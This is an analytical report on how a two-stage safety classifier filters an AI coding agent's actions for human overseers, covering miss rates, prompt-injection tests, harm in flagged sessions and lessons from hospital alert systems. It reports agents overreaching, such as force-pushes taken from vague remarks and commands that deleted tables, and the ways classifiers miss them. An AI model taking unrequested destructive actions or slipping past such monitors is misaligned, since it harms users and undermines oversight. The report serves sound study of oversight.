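Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary ones from its employees' work, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

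The first stage alone would have blocked about one in 12 ordinary actions. The second stage releases 95% of those false alarms, but it also releases about 11% of the overreach and 4% of the leaks that the first stage had stopped.

Whether that is a good trade for a human overseer depends on how many requests the person can read. Suppose an overseer received the flagged actions from the earlier example of 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The first stage alone would send about 93 requests, nine of them dangerous, while both stages together would send about 12, eight of them dangerous. An overseer with time for 50 careful reads would catch an average of 4.5 dangerous actions with the first stage alone and 7.5 with both. The first stage alone would be better only for an overseer who can carefully read more than about 83 requests.

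The 17% is a rough estimate, based on nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% interval from 9% to 30%. The true miss rate could also be higher than the measured rate. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the first stage and to choose what information the classifier receives, and systems tend to do better on cases that helped to shape them. The 5.7% is more precise, with an interval from 4.4% to 7.3%, but it is based on invented leaks.

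In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a remark like "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a pull request, as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

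Later tests used different material, so their results do not form a trend. The classifier missed 11% of the commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without permission checks, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves.

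### Harm in flagged sessions

The best available comparison of the two modes in real work is still between flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic took the sessions only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. The grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, with 10 meaning irreversible harm to a whole company, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity score was at least 7, but the gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

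These percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged as well as on how many did harm. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, and 20 in each were seriously harmful. If the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if, for example, attempts that the classifier blocked also caused sessions to be flagged. Anthropic does not give the numbers of flagged or total sessions, which would show whether one mode was safer.

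Because users chose their own mode, auto mode would also look safer than it is if they chose it for less risky work. But auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, since the agent stops less often. Each session then has more chances to go wrong, so a per-session comparison would understate auto mode's advantage.

Using a model as the grader could bias the comparison toward auto mode. If the grader, like the classifier, tends to treat vague remarks as consent, it will score some unrequested harm as requested. Those are the cases auto mode is most likely to let through, so the error would make auto mode look better relative to manual approval. To check for this, people could regrade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each had used.

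A fairer comparison may now be possible. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that by 12 November 2026 auto mode was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Comparing plans before and after the change would remove much of the effect of users' own choices, if Anthropic counted harm per action in all sessions, not just flagged ones.

Reports from companies that use auto mode give examples of its use but little evidence about safety. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports for Anthropic that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, which Vorwerck presents as a sign that the classifier is useful. However, false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, about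 10% of sessions with 26 such actions will contain at least one false alarm.

### What to sort by

The earlier condition for when a request is worth reading can also be used to rank requests. A check is most valuable when the action is likely to be dangerous, the loss would be large, and the overseer could recognise the danger. Sorting by only one of these factors can put the wrong requests first, as the invented figures below illustrate.

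| Action | Chance that it is dangerous | Loss if it is | Average loss that a perfect check would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a file that version control can restore | 5% | 5 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Send a file outside the company | 0.5% | 40 hours | 12 minutes |
| Run a well-tested job on the live database | 0.001% | 1,000 hours | 36 seconds |

The second action most deserves the overseer's time, although the first is the most likely to go wrong and the third could do the most damage.

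Sorting alerts by potential harm alone has caused problems in hospitals. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital classed as "very severe". Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides saw a reason to make a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. A single combination of blood-thinning drugs caused half of the alerts, partly because the software looked for overlaps over too long a period. Many of the "very severe" alerts warned of interactions that would have been dangerous but were not actually occurring.

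It is also hard to agree on what severity means. The experts consulted for *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* thought it should mainly reflect the balance of risk and benefit from using two drugs together. That balance depends on the patient, but companies that sell alert databases have to rate interactions for patients in general. One expert argued that an interaction should count as more severe if the drug has an easy alternative, because there is then less reason to accept any risk. The same problem arises when filtering an agent's actions. The same command to delete a folder is trivial if a backup exists and serious if it does not. When Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, the simulated reviewers often disagreed about which actions were safe.

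Singapore's 2026 expert consensus on AI safety research recommends calibrating human decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Under the Singapore government's own framework, humans should approve high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a human. OpenAI's browser agent Operator asks the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

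Reversibility is a useful criterion because a mistake nobody reviewed does less harm if someone can undo it, which is why auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project. Uncertainty is useful because the overseer's answer helps most when the filter could be wrong whether it allows or blocks the action. If the filter rates an action as almost certainly dangerous, it can block the action without asking the overseer. But a filter can also assign high confidence to a wrong rating, and sorting by its uncertainty then hides those mistakes from the overseer.

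The Singapore group also favours "graduated autonomy", in which an agent that has proved reliable needs fewer approvals. This recommendation is based on expert agreement, not on a trial showing that it keeps people safe. An agent would have to complete about 3,000 actions without a dangerous one before an observer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its actions are dangerous. Someone must also have checked those actions properly, because reflexive approvals are little evidence of reliability. The record may no longer apply once the developer updates the model.

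A filter that reads only the command will miss any harm that its text doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the agent did exactly what the user had asked. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a routine database update also deleted three tables. The paper instead proposes running the command in a sandbox first and judging a short report of what changed. For the database update, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to block the command.

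The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes long, compared with 62.5 for the raw record, and a decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report. A report that short could also help a human overseer. The method would work less well for actions such as sending an email, whose effects a sandbox cannot reproduce.

### Whether overseers stay alert and practised

A successful filter leaves the overseer with a few difficult requests, many of them dangerous. That should help the overseer stay alert, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Clinicians at the Brigham clinics responded to alerts modestly more often after the clinics removed the least severe ones. Doctors advised by pharmacists accepted most of the advice that reached them, though a colleague's advice is harder to dismiss than a pop-up. The evidence from agents is less encouraging. In Yan's test of permission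 policies, automated sorting made overreach much more common among the prompts, but people blocked no more of it. The session was too short to show how an overseer responds to one request a day instead of hundreds.

Filtering out routine requests also gives users less practice at oversight. Those requests keep the user informed of what the agent is doing, even if most need no decision. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pull requests in the morning. If repeated blocks had stopped that agent at 3 a.m., the engineer would have had to reconstruct five hours of unseen work before judging the next step. Mitchell and colleagues' argument that overseers lose skill when they hand over the work applies especially here, but nobody has measured the loss.

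Some users maintain their reviewing skills by checking one kind of action themselves. Vorwerck reports that a Gusto engineer checks every step by hand when working on live infrastructure, and that a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. These users see whole sequences of consequential actions, including the ordinary ones, so they can learn what is normal. However, Anthropic chose to feature these customers, and their habits may be unusual.

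An organisation could also add a few randomly chosen low-risk actions to the overseer's requests. In the example with both stages of the filter, adding ten such actions to the 12 flagged ones would lower the share of dangerous requests from about two-thirds to just over a third, which is still high. The sample would give the overseer regular practice with ordinary requests, but it would rarely reveal a mistake by the filter, since only about one in 580 of the actions the filter passed would be dangerous.

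Researchers could test whether rare requests preserve judgement by randomly assigning agents' users to see either every request or only the riskiest ones, then planting the same dangerous actions in both groups' requests after several months. Users who see only the riskiest requests might refuse more of the dangerous actions because they are less tired, or fewer because they no longer follow the agent's work. None of the hospital or agent studies has both included known dangerous cases and run long enough to show which effect is larger.
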